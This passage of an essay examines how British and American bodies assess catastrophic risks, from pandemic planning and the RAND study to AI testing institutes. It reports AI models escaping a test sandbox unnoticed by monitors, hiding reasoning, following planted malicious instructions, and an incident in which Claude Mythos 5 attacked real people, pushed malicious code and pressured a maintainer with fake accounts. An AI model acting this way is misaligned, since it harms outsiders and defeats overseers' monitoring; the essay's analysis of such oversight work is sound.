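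A reader objects below the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot know whether they are right that restrictions on AI are unnecessary or would probably increase the danger. This objection is harder to answer. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in a footnote to the general complaint that forecasters may also underestimate the risk, saying that the burden of proof falls on those who want to limit freedom. That principle is reasonable for most laws but less persuasive when waiting for proof could be fatal. It also doesn't settle how much a government should spend on research or preparation, which restrict nobody.

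Any budget implies a probability, as Posner's division shows, so refusing to state one doesn't avoid the judgement. A stated figure is also easier to challenge. If Sencer had put the chance of a swine flu pandemic at 10% in March 1976, someone could have asked him in July why he had not lowered it.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) suggests giving more than one number for a risk. Suppose you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, and at most four do. Lohn calls the lower figure "belief", meaning the strength of the evidence for something, and the upper one "plausibility", meaning what remains after subtracting the evidence against it. The gap between them shows how much you don't know. A single estimate based on the visible sides would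 put the chance of a star at one in three, which doesn't show that half the die is unknown.

An expert who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 25% might have good evidence for that figure, with belief (the probability the evidence supports) and plausibility (the probability it doesn't rule out) both at 25%. Or the expert might have almost no evidence either way, with a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%. A minister would want to know which. But the plausibility figure would suit an office that wanted to frighten people, because it is high for nearly any claim that nobody has investigated. A centre that reported both figures would have to show, year by year, that its research was bringing them closer together.

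## National risk assessments in Britain and the United States

The British and American governments both assess some of the dangers that Posner's proposed centre would cover, though neither country has such a centre. In Britain, the department that would respond to an emergency also judges how likely it is and how severe it could be. In 2022 the US Congress ordered a study of global catastrophes, and the government paid an outside research organisation to carry it out.

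### How Britain scores a risk

The National Security Risk Assessment is the British government's secret ranking of the most serious emergencies that could happen in the next few years. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the other departments, compiles it. Since 2008 the government has also published a version, the National Risk Register, which leaves out some highly sensitive subjects.

Each risk has an owner, normally the department that handles the subject. The health department owns pandemics, for example, and the energy department owns a national power cut. The owner begins by describing a reasonable worst case, the most severe version of the risk that planners judge plausible enough to prepare for. Under internal guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), this scenario should be "challenging yet plausible" and supported by evidence such as intelligence reports, accurate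 data or past events. All owners have to describe a worst case so that nobody compares the mildest version of one risk with the worst version of another.

Under the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, the owner also estimates the risk's likelihood and impact. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives the scales. Likelihood is the chance that the event will happen within five years, or within two for an attack, because malicious threats can change quickly.

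| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | Significant |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic |

The impact score depends on the most severe consequences across seven areas, including human welfare, the economy and essential services.

Panels of experts then challenge the result. In the Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 1 Report* (2025), the government promised eight permanent panels, each with an independent chair. Under older guidance, also released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the experts' recommendations went to the risk owners "for their consideration". Departments still own the risks, so they presumably still make the final decision.

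These scales suit floods and power cuts much better than the dangers Posner had in mind. A national power cut already scores 5 for impact, so an event that ended civilisation could not score any higher. A likelihood of 1 covers everything below about 1 in 2,500 a year, and Posner's two-kilometre asteroid, at 1 in 250,000 a year, is a hundred times less likely than that. Owners also leave out highly unlikely extremes when they choose the worst case. This is sensible for deciding how many emergency generators to buy, but it sets a cutoff like the one Posner used to dismiss comets.

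### Preparing for influenza

From 2005 until just before Covid-19, British assessments consistently described pandemic influenza as the most serious emergency the country faced. Heather Hallett, a former judge, chairs the public inquiry into how Britain prepared for Covid-19 and responded to it. In the inquiry's *Module 1 report*, Hallett (2024) concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

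The assessments' two scenarios for new human diseases were an influenza pandemic and an outbreak of some other new infection.

| Year | Influenza: deaths | Influenza: ill | Other new infection: deaths | Other new infection: ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | Half the population | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |

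Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in Britain, about a quarter of the number in the influenza scenario and a thousand times the number in the other scenario.

The low figures came from SARS, a coronavirus that caused an outbreak in 2002 and 2003. In February 2013 a committee of experts on dangerous pathogens told the health department that another new infection was likely, but that nobody could yet say more about its likelihood or impact. The department then used SARS as its only model. In its scenario, as with SARS, the disease killed a large share of the people it infected but did not spread very widely. The official assessment gave a figure of 200 deaths, although the experts had said they did not know how bad the next infection would be.

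The two scenarios also assumed different government responses. In 2019 the influenza figures assumed no countermeasures, while the figures for the other infection assumed that officials would trace patients' contacts and contain the outbreak. The influenza scenario had 4,100 times as many deaths, partly because of these assumptions. Using a worst case for every risk was supposed to prevent such uneven comparisons.

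Leaving countermeasures out of the influenza scenario also led planners to treat mass illness as inevitable. They prepared to cope with it and gave little thought to stopping a disease from spreading. Britain had no system for testing and tracing that it could expand in a pandemic. Nor had anyone assessed the side effects of a lockdown, and the 2020 lockdown helped to cause a 25% fall in national output within two months.

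Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister, David Cameron, in October 2013 that the national risk assessment was not consistently leading to decisions about prevention. He raised this with officials twice more in 2014, and told the inquiry that he had been "beginning to sound like a broken record".

Hallett disagreed with several witnesses who described Covid-19 as a "black swan", an event that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, because the SARS and MERS coronavirus outbreaks had already shown that a larger one was possible. She accepted that influenza was, and still is, the greatest pandemic risk, and that it was rational to plan for both influenza and a small outbreak like SARS. She thought the fundamental error was having no scenario for a different disease that spread as widely as influenza.

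### How far ownership was to blame

The health department's risk was at the top of the list for about fourteen years. If McCluskey's argument applied to the owner of a risk, the department should have used that position to win money and attention. But in 2020 the government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and officials virtually abandoned it as soon as they had to use it. A frightening official estimate was not enough to get the country ready, which fits Posner's account of why politicians neglect disasters better than it fits McCluskey's remark.

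Officials somewhat exaggerated the risk of influenza, probably by accident. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, they told him that the chance of a pandemic was 3% a year, based on three pandemics in the twentieth century, and that the reasonable worst case was 750,000 deaths. A busy minister could easily read this as a 3% chance each year of 750,000 deaths. But only the 1918 pandemic was anywhere near that severe, so the same record suggests that the chance of one that bad is about 1% a year.

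The errors about other diseases made the country seem safer. According to successive assessments from 2008 to 2019, the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS, which would be the basis for dealing with any future outbreak. Hallett's inquiry repeatedly asked for the plan but received only two health agencies' interim plans, and Hallett was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed. A department that reports on its own readiness has little reason to check whether such a plan exists.

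Ownership was only one of the causes. Experts throughout the Western world agreed that influenza was the greatest danger of this kind. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit in charge of the assessment, told the inquiry that her staff lacked the capacity to work with several pandemic scenarios. Britain also had no rival estimate of the kind Niskanen favoured. Wales relied on the British assessment, Northern Ireland followed the same approach, and Scotland's main change was to use its own population figures.

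An independent office would have consulted the same experts and would probably have ranked influenza first as well. The health department's ownership of the risk therefore does little to explain that ranking, but it helps to explain why the mistakes lasted so long. An outsider could have found them by asking for the SARS plan, or by noticing that the two scenarios made opposite assumptions, without having to predict a coronavirus pandemic. The British system chose its scenarios badly and so neglected other kinds of pandemic, but there is little sign that the department inflated the threat to serve its own interests.

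### What the government has changed

Two of Hallett's ten recommendations, listed in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations*, would have weakened the departments' control. The Cabinet Office would take over from the lead department in emergencies that affect the whole of society, and Parliament would create an independent body to advise on preparations and assess how ready the country was. In her statement on the inquiry's *Module 1 Report*, Hallett introduced this body with the words "most importantly".

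The government left departments in charge of their own risks, arguing that they have the expertise and contacts, but gave the Cabinet Office a larger role in the most serious ones. It took longer to decide about the independent body. In January 2025 it promised to consider how best to get independent advice, which Markson (2025), in *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*, described as a swerve. By July it had decided that a new statutory body was unnecessary, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025). Instead, the Cabinet Office would have the UK Resilience Academy, which trains people to handle emergencies, convene panels of outside experts. The panels would examine the plans for one major risk at a time, and the government would publish their conclusions unless they were secret.

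The panels were due to start work in April 2026. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) reported that the department had run a pilot in December 2025, but it had not yet launched the full programme. Panels that read the documents and interview officials might well find that a plan does not exist. But they would have less protection than a body created by law, because a government that disliked their conclusions could stop convening them without asking Parliament.

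The scenarios have also been slow to change. In 2021 the Cabinet Office commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to review its methods. The resulting report, *Building resilience*, recommended a range of scenarios for every risk. The 2022 assessment included more general scenarios for pandemics and new infections. But in 2025 the government still defended a single reasonable worst case as the right benchmark for equipment and skills that would be useful in many emergencies. It is now reviewing the method again, partly to consider multiple scenarios, and expects to make changes from 2027.

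The Academy also advised against prioritising risks by likelihood, because likelihood is so hard to estimate. It recommended setting priorities by impact and by how well prepared the country is, and Hallett agreed. Looking at preparedness shows where more spending would achieve something, which Parson complained that Posner's rule ignored. But giving likelihood too little weight would make it easier for an office to keep a favourite hazard on the list, and a department could move its own risk up by reporting that it was badly prepared.

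The latest register, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), was published on 14 July and covers 87 risks and eight linked scenarios. The 2025 edition had 89 risks, according to the BCI's *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025). New entries include a widespread failure of digital systems, interference in democracy and serious disruption to the criminal courts and prisons. The government raised the impact rating for a failure of the water supply to 5 after further analysis showed that it would damage essential services much more than officials had expected.

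Pandemic planners no longer assume influenza. The register now describes a "disease X", caused by an as yet unidentified germ, with a catastrophic impact and a likelihood of between 5% and 25% over five years. That is roughly 1% to 6% a year, which is consistent with the old figure of 3%. In the worst case, half the population still falls ill, as in the influenza scenario, although according to the government's guide the real share could be higher or lower. The health department's agency for infectious disease now publishes a more detailed assessment, the UK Government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025). It gives planners more scenarios, but its method is similar to the Cabinet Office's, so it is not really an independent estimate.

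In July 2025 the government also published its first public analysis of chronic risks, which are long-term problems that gradually damage the economy, security or way of life. It identified 26, including climate change and antibiotic-resistant bacteria. Officials assess them by a separate method, because it makes little sense to estimate the chance that something already happening will occur within five years. Those responsible for sudden risks must now show how chronic risks could make those emergencies worse.

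This partly answers Hallett's complaint that the assessments ignored long-term risks. A danger that builds up slowly and then strikes suddenly still doesn't fit well into either list. An accident with a powerful AI system could be as sudden as a power cut, but the UK Government's guide lists the evolving impact of AI as a chronic risk, and mentions AI among the sudden risks mainly because it makes cyber attacks faster and easier.

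### The American study of six catastrophes

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 is much closer to Posner's subject. Under the U.S. Code, a global catastrophic risk is one that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and an existential risk is one that could end in human extinction. Congress told the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment with other senior officials, including those responsible for health, energy, defence, space and geology.

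Congress required the report to include expert estimates of the total risk over the next thirty years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences, and estimates for each major threat where these were feasible and credible. The report also had to say whether the risk was likely to rise or fall over the next ten years. The first report was due by December 2023, and later ones are due every ten years.

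The Act gives the same officials the job of planning the response. They must add to the government's existing emergency plans a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe, even if much of the country's critical infrastructure stops working for a long time. They must also encourage people to prepare so that they do not have to rely on government relief. An earlier bill, described in *Senate Report 117-254*, would have given both the assessment and the response strategy to one committee, and required FEMA to test the plan in a national exercise.

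Homeland Security and FEMA asked an outside research centre to do the assessment. The RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, runs the centre for the department under contract. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) summarised existing knowledge about six hazards, with one to three people working on each. They covered the causes, the possible consequences, the quality of the evidence and the likely direction of the risk. One of their reviewers was Baruch Fischhoff, the psychologist who had questioned Posner's main argument in 2005.

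| Hazard | Likelihood | Next ten years | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | Global devastation about once in 10 million years | Steady or falling | Craters and observations |
| Supervolcanoes | An eruption about once in 15,000 years | Steady or falling | Clear geological record, with gaps |
| Nuclear war | Estimates from negligible to over 80% this century | Rising | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
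| Climate change | Below 1% for warming of more than 4°C | Rising | Good for the near future, weaker for later decades |
| Pandemics | No figure | Rising | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for laboratory accidents and attacks |
| AI | No figure | Apparently rising, by an unknown amount | Very little |

According to RAND's figures, a supervolcano eruption is about 670 times as likely as a collision with a three-kilometre asteroid. Both would get the same likelihood score of 1 on the British scale, because their chances over five years are only about 0.03% and 0.00005%.

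Willis and his colleagues chose not to focus on probabilities, and their summary gives no combined probability for the next thirty years. Any such figure would depend mostly on which estimate of nuclear war they picked, and they would also have to guess at the risk from AI. If the chance of nuclear war this century is 80% and the annual chance is constant, the chance over thirty years is about 38%. If the chance this century is negligible, so is the thirty-year chance. They instead compared the hazards by the quality of the evidence and by how much of the world each would affect. This is more honest than the British scenario's figure of 200 deaths, but it gives Congress little help in dividing a budget between pandemics and nuclear war. Without an estimate from RAND, nobody will be able to check later whether it overstated the risk.

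Incentives may have had some effect on the recommendations. The team called for more federally funded research to reduce the uncertainty, and RAND is funded largely by research contracts. Parson's argument about grants would predict this from a body that assesses risks without responding to them. But Congress had used the Act to tell the department to explain what limited its ability to assess the risks and how more research or resources could help. More research may also be a good idea, particularly on engineered pandemics, where the evidence is so weak.

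The team also recommended that governments develop plans for a hazard once there is adequate evidence about it. That would suit asteroids, but it could delay planning for AI and engineered pandemics, which researchers understand least. The team partly guarded against this by also advising governments to adapt their plans to uncertainty that research cannot remove.

RAND reported less danger than it could have. It said that the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes was steady or falling, and it did not identify climate change as an existential risk. In his commentary *Global Existential Risks*, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. welcomed this and pointed out that the president and several federal agencies had called climate change an existential threat. RAND, a contractor, had therefore contradicted its sponsor's public position. It did not mention the disagreement, and Pielke thought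 this omission was probably smart politics.

Pielke credited the study's independence and contrasted it with the National Climate Assessment, which he complained the White House had organised under heavy influence from political appointees and activists. Pielke has long criticised alarming claims about the climate, so RAND's conclusion suited him. The conclusion is also narrower than it may sound. The study tested, among other things, whether climate change could kill a quarter of the population, and the authors found no published research suggesting a single event on that scale. A disaster could set civilisation back badly while killing far fewer people. In their summary, the authors still described warming above 4°C as potentially catastrophic.

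Pielke wanted the government to update the assessment every year or two, but the law does not require another until 2033. The wait may do little harm in the case of supervolcanoes, but it is very long for AI.

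## Government bodies that test AI systems

Of the six hazards in the RAND study, AI had the thinnest evidence. Britain and the United States have offices that collect such evidence by testing the most capable AI models, often before their release. These offices get their budgets and instructions from politicians, and their access to the models from the companies whose products they judge. This makes them a good case for studying which pressures on an assessing body are strongest.

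### Two institutes and their new names

Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it in 2025. The British institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the institute's mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI, and says the institute studied more than 30 leading systems in two years. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

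| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Parent department | Science, Innovation and Technology | Commerce |
| Renamed | February 2025 | June 2025 |
| Yearly budget | £66 million (2025) | About $15 million (2026) |
| Technical staff | Over 100 (2025) | About 40 at most |
| Power to make companies submit models | None | None |

The figure for CAISI's budget comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants CAISI to have more money. IFP gets $15 million a year by adding a $10 million appropriation to half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. It puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000, so that budget would pay for no more than 43 of them, even if CAISI bought no computing power. IFP says the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the government's budget. If Britain's spending is taken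 to be the £66 million that AISI advertised in 2025, the figure would be closer to $350 million, still more than twenty times CAISI's budget.

Both governments gave these bodies new instructions when they renamed them. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said that AISI would concentrate on threats to security, such as weapons and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. He told CAISI to study demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, to assess foreign AI systems, and to resist foreign rules that burden American companies.

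That last duty is unusual for an assessing body, because it gives CAISI a reason to want American models to look safe.

CAISI's next budget request relies on the agency's value to American industry rather than on fear. In their *NIST Budget Update*, Gates and Szakal (2026) reported that the administration wanted to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes by 14%. They listed speeding up innovation and securing America's "technological and marketplace dominance" as the first purpose, and testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats as the second. According to IFP, officials prepared the request before the spring of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI released models that could carry out large cyberattacks on their own. The agency's budget was due to more than double because its work suited the government of the day, much as bureaus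 in Australia had grown.

Outsiders have cited danger to argue for more funding. IFP's paper begins with the government's surprise at those models, then estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year. This fits the pattern McCluskey describes, but IFP makes a good point that weeks after Anthropic released its model, the agency that defends the country's critical infrastructure still had no access to it. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already agreed in January that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported. A draft House bill would authorise $100 million a year, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Bipartisan Bill Would Lock In $100M/Year for Federal AI Standards Body*, though an authorisation only permits Congress to spend the money.

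### Testing by permission

Neither institute can order a company to hand over a model. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements" and hopes to develop good practice with the companies. AISI also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, one of the developers whose models it tests.

In August 2026, the American government finished a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, weeks after AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into companies' systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). More than a month later, the White House had still not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders could not tell what the companies had agreed to or whether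 they were doing it.

Some testers told the news site Axios that companies now give them far less time with a model before release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) adds that computing costs also limit them. Hurried tests are biased towards reassurance, because a tester can show that a model is able to do something dangerous by seeing it happen once, but needs a long search to show that it can't.

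### The Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026 President Trump created an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report, says it will coordinate federal efforts to keep America in the lead and protect its people's interests. Clayton leads the task force and is also the director of national intelligence. Tulsi Gabbard held that job when she dismissed the acting head of the National Intelligence Council. The other initial members run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology office and the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff.

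The name reflects Trump's wish to replace the term "artificial intelligence" throughout the government. CAISI may have changed its name again as a result, since AISI's October post mentions a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence" as a partner. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider "super intelligence" more an aspiration than a description. The term exaggerates what the technology can do without implying that it is dangerous, which suits a government that wants to lead the industry.

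The Force appears to coordinate policy and has no published duty to assess risks. Its first visible results concern the White House accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies that signed it on 29 September as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. The accord had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some with the Force in early December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to set up an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due a month later, when the companies also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance.

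These steps could produce useful evidence, but the auditors have no deadline. Each company will also hire its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please the company. A Force that wanted to exaggerate the danger from AI is unlikely to have left the checking to auditors the companies hire.

### What AISI found about monitoring

AISI's recent work shows how one set of results can sound alarming or reassuring. Companies often use one AI model to monitor another and stop it before it does harm. The monitor may see the other model's actions, its written reasoning, or both. In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews to warn that such monitoring was likely to become less effective. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) then reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that, in tests from the following months, many of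 the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The best earlier model had managed only six-minute problems. When a model can do more without writing, a monitor has less to read. Some of these figures appear in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

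In another test, AISI told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. A monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Across all runs, it escaped unnoticed about 16% of the time.

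Both percentages are correct. The 45% better measures what the model could do if it tried, and the 16% better measures what it did when told to. AISI gave the information needed for both figures, rather than publishing only the 45% to frighten people or only the 16% to please Anthropic.

The Phoenix article includes other reassuring results. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions. Recent models had become better at leaving things out of their written reasoning when told to, but could not easily sustain this over tens of thousands of words. AISI had no data on how often they do this in ordinary use. It tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with the safeguards off. A newer model escaped unnoticed in 32% of its attempts, a higher rate than the early models but lower than Mythos 5.2.

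AISI has published good news before. In 2025 it reported that its experts needed more than seven hours to find a general way around one model's safeguards against biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for a model released six months earlier. But they got past the safeguards of every system they tested, so the same results could have been presented as bad news.

The titles of the two monitoring reports and of the accompanying post, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), lean towards alarm. Monitoring is one of the institute's research priorities, and a worsening problem is a good reason to fund research on it. Four of the five people who wrote the May forecast also worked on the December report that confirmed it. The results may still be right, but somebody else should repeat the tests.

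### An accident in AISI's own test

In July 2026 AISI caused the kind of incident it exists to prevent. It had set AI agents a hacking puzzle, with open internet access and some safety filters turned off, to see what a real attacker could do with such agents. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and contained the problem in about an hour. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent had acted against real people or organisations unconnected to the test. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) says nobody came to harm.

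Like the Brookhaven laboratory, AISI was judging an experiment of its own that put outsiders at risk. It had good reason to keep quiet, because admitting the mistake could discourage companies from lending it their models and would show that a safety body had been careless. But it published the incident report a week after the discovery and paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and a review of how the institute designs tests. AISI resumed most testing at the start of October.

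Its investigation of the model came three weeks later. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

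An institute in this position might be tempted to blame the model for the institute's own lapse. AISI partly avoided this by writing that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. It also didn't single out one company. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 was responsible for incidents in 9 of its 43 runs, which leaves one incident in the other 79 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues nonetheless found similar behaviour in models from other companies when they replayed the test.

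They recommend that testers treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to think it is in a simulation. This rule would lead to more alarms, including some about models that would behave better outside a test. But in July the model mistook real people for simulated ones.

Anthropic published its assessment on the same day. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the company and the institute disagree about why newer models behaved better in the same situation. The models may have been trained better, or they may have noticed that they were being tested. The first explanation would suit a company that sells the models, and the second would suit an institute that studies hidden dangers. Two interested parties with access to much of the same evidence are more useful than one, as in Dewatripont and Tirole's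 model of advocates, though neither is an independent judge of how AISI ran its test.

### METR and the International AI Safety Report

METR, a non-profit outside government that tests AI models, faced a similar question. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims it did not intend. In October METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

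A minister needs both parts of this verdict. Hearing only that METR agreed with Anthropic would make the minister relax too much, and hearing only about the evidence might suggest that a disaster was close. METR's reason was the models' limited ability, so the verdict will hold only until the models improve.

The verdict also supports more assessment, as Parson's argument about research money would predict, but an honest tester with weak evidence would say the same. METR's dependence on Anthropic for access does not seem to have softened the verdict. Anthropic showed METR examples that it withheld from the public, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, though the public cannot check this without seeing the examples.

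The International AI Safety Report summarises research for governments and makes no policy recommendations. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. AISI provides its secretariat, but independent experts decide what it says, and a panel nominated by about thirty countries and several international bodies comments on drafts. Where experts disagree, the report is supposed to describe the range of views instead of averaging them. The first full edition, in January 2025, said that some experts considered it implausible that humans would lose control of AI in the next several years, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to need attention.

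The report's advisers disagree just as widely. They include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who wants governments to disregard estimates of that risk. Panel members can also have a dissent recorded, and one did so in the 2024 interim edition, objecting that the wording made humanity's prospects seem bleak whatever anyone did. Readers can therefore find a complaint about alarmism in the report itself, which they could not in the secret British risk assessments of the 2010s. However, a range from implausible to likely gives a minister almost no help in deciding what to do.

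### The charge of spreading fear

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening people to win rules that would burden its smaller rivals. He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, described being afraid of the technology. A month later Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar charge after Anthropic reported that hackers working for China had used its model. He thought the company wanted governments to regulate openly published models out of existence.

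The motive is plausible. A large company can pay for lawyers and safety tests more easily than a small one, and a company that calls its product dangerous is also telling customers that the product is powerful. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had supported a Californian safety law that exempted businesses with annual revenue below $500 million. This answers the claim about start-ups well, but not LeCun's, because large companies also publish models openly. Sacks had made his career investing in technology companies, so he was not a neutral judge of regulation either.

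The charge of exaggerating risk is weaker against the two government institutes, CAISI and AISI. Neither can write rules or competes for customers. CAISI asked for money mainly by promising American success. AISI reports plenty of alarming results, but it also reports the refusals, the escapes its monitor caught and the limits of its tests. An institute can still exaggerate while reporting everything it finds, if it studies only the problems that are getting worse.

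### The charge of being too mild

The opposite complaint is that the institutes depend too much on the companies they assess. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argued in 2024 that voluntary testing leaves companies in control of what an outside tester can examine. That April, Politico reported that most of the leading companies had not yet let the British institute test their models before release. Testers who have had to wait for access may hesitate to write anything that would lead a company to withdraw it.

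Governments that hope for growth add to the pressure. In February 2025, Britain announced AISI's new name together with an agreement to explore using Anthropic's models in public services. The same department was then responsible for testing the company's products and for encouraging the government to use them. In the United States, IFP supports a bill that would create a foundation through which companies and charities could help fund CAISI's work. The foundation might make up for a tight budget, but it would give CAISI another reason not to offend the industry.

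AISI has published unflattering figures about named models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which counts against the charge. But it identified the newer model in the sandbox test only by a code name, Derwent, and did not name the developer, which fits the charge better. There may be a sound reason, such as an agreement about an unreleased product, but customers cannot ask the developer about the 32% without knowing who it is.

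### What would separate the two charges

Both charges can be true. An institute could exaggerate the general danger to help its budget and go easy on particular companies to keep them cooperative. Counting alarming and reassuring statements would miss this, so it is better to look separately at the institute's forecasts, its findings on individual models and what it doesn't publish.

Forecasts about AI models are much easier to check than forecasts of extinction, because new models come out every few months. Suppose an institute made 40 predictions about what the next year's models could do and gave each a 70% chance. If those estimates were accurate, about 28 predictions would come true. If only 20 did, the institute would probably be overstating progress, since luck alone would produce a result that low less than 1% of the time. If 36 did, it would probably be understating progress. Models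 tend to improve at many things at once, so luck would matter more than this suggests, and several years of predictions would be a better test than one. AISI's remark that some changes came faster than it expected is a small sign that it had not exaggerated in May, although AISI was assessing its own work.

One can compare the models that an institute needs permission to test with those that anyone can download. In September 2025 CAISI reported that agents built on the most secure model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average twelve times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. Lutnick used the results to warert against relying on foreign AI. The finding suited CAISI's sponsor, but DeepSeek publishes its models, so other researchers can repeat the test. The same gap would confirm that CAISI had reported a real weakness,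 while a smaller one would probably mean that its duty to promote American AI had affected its work.

Outsiders rarely see the most direct evidence of whether an institute's reports are slanted. A list of every test the institute has run would show whether it tends to leave out dull results or embarrassing ones. Drafts from before and after a company's comments would show whether the wording became milder, and whether the company had corrected a mistake or removed a true finding. Neither AISI nor CAISI routinely publishes such records, so the same reports can seem to confirm suspicions of both alarmism and timidity.

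## Designs meant to keep assessments credible

AISI and CAISI have few legal safeguards against pressure from ministers or companies, but other public bodies have rules meant to keep assessors honest. A government setting up a centre for catastrophic risk could separate the people who assess a danger from those who respond to it, protect the assessors' funding and jobs, commission rival assessments, publish methods and probabilities, or require the centre to drop risks as well as add them.

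### Separating assessment from response

A responding body can gain by exaggerating a danger or its own readiness for one. Giving the estimate to somebody else weakens both incentives.

After US agencies' decisions on saccharin, formaldehyde and asbestos came under attack, Congress ordered a study of how agencies assessed such risks. A committee of the National Academies considered whether agencies should assess risks in one place and decide what to do about them in another. The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), usually known as the Red Book, recommended no radical reorganisation, because the basic problem was missing data, which moving staff to a different office would not supply. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains that the committee wanted a clear conceptual line between describing a risk and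 deciding how much to give up to reduce it. But the committee feared that separate staffs would stop talking to each other.

Data are even scarcer for catastrophic risks, but that strengthens the case for separate staff. With little data, an assessment depends mostly on judgement, and the assessor's wishes can affect a judgement more easily than a calculation from measurements.

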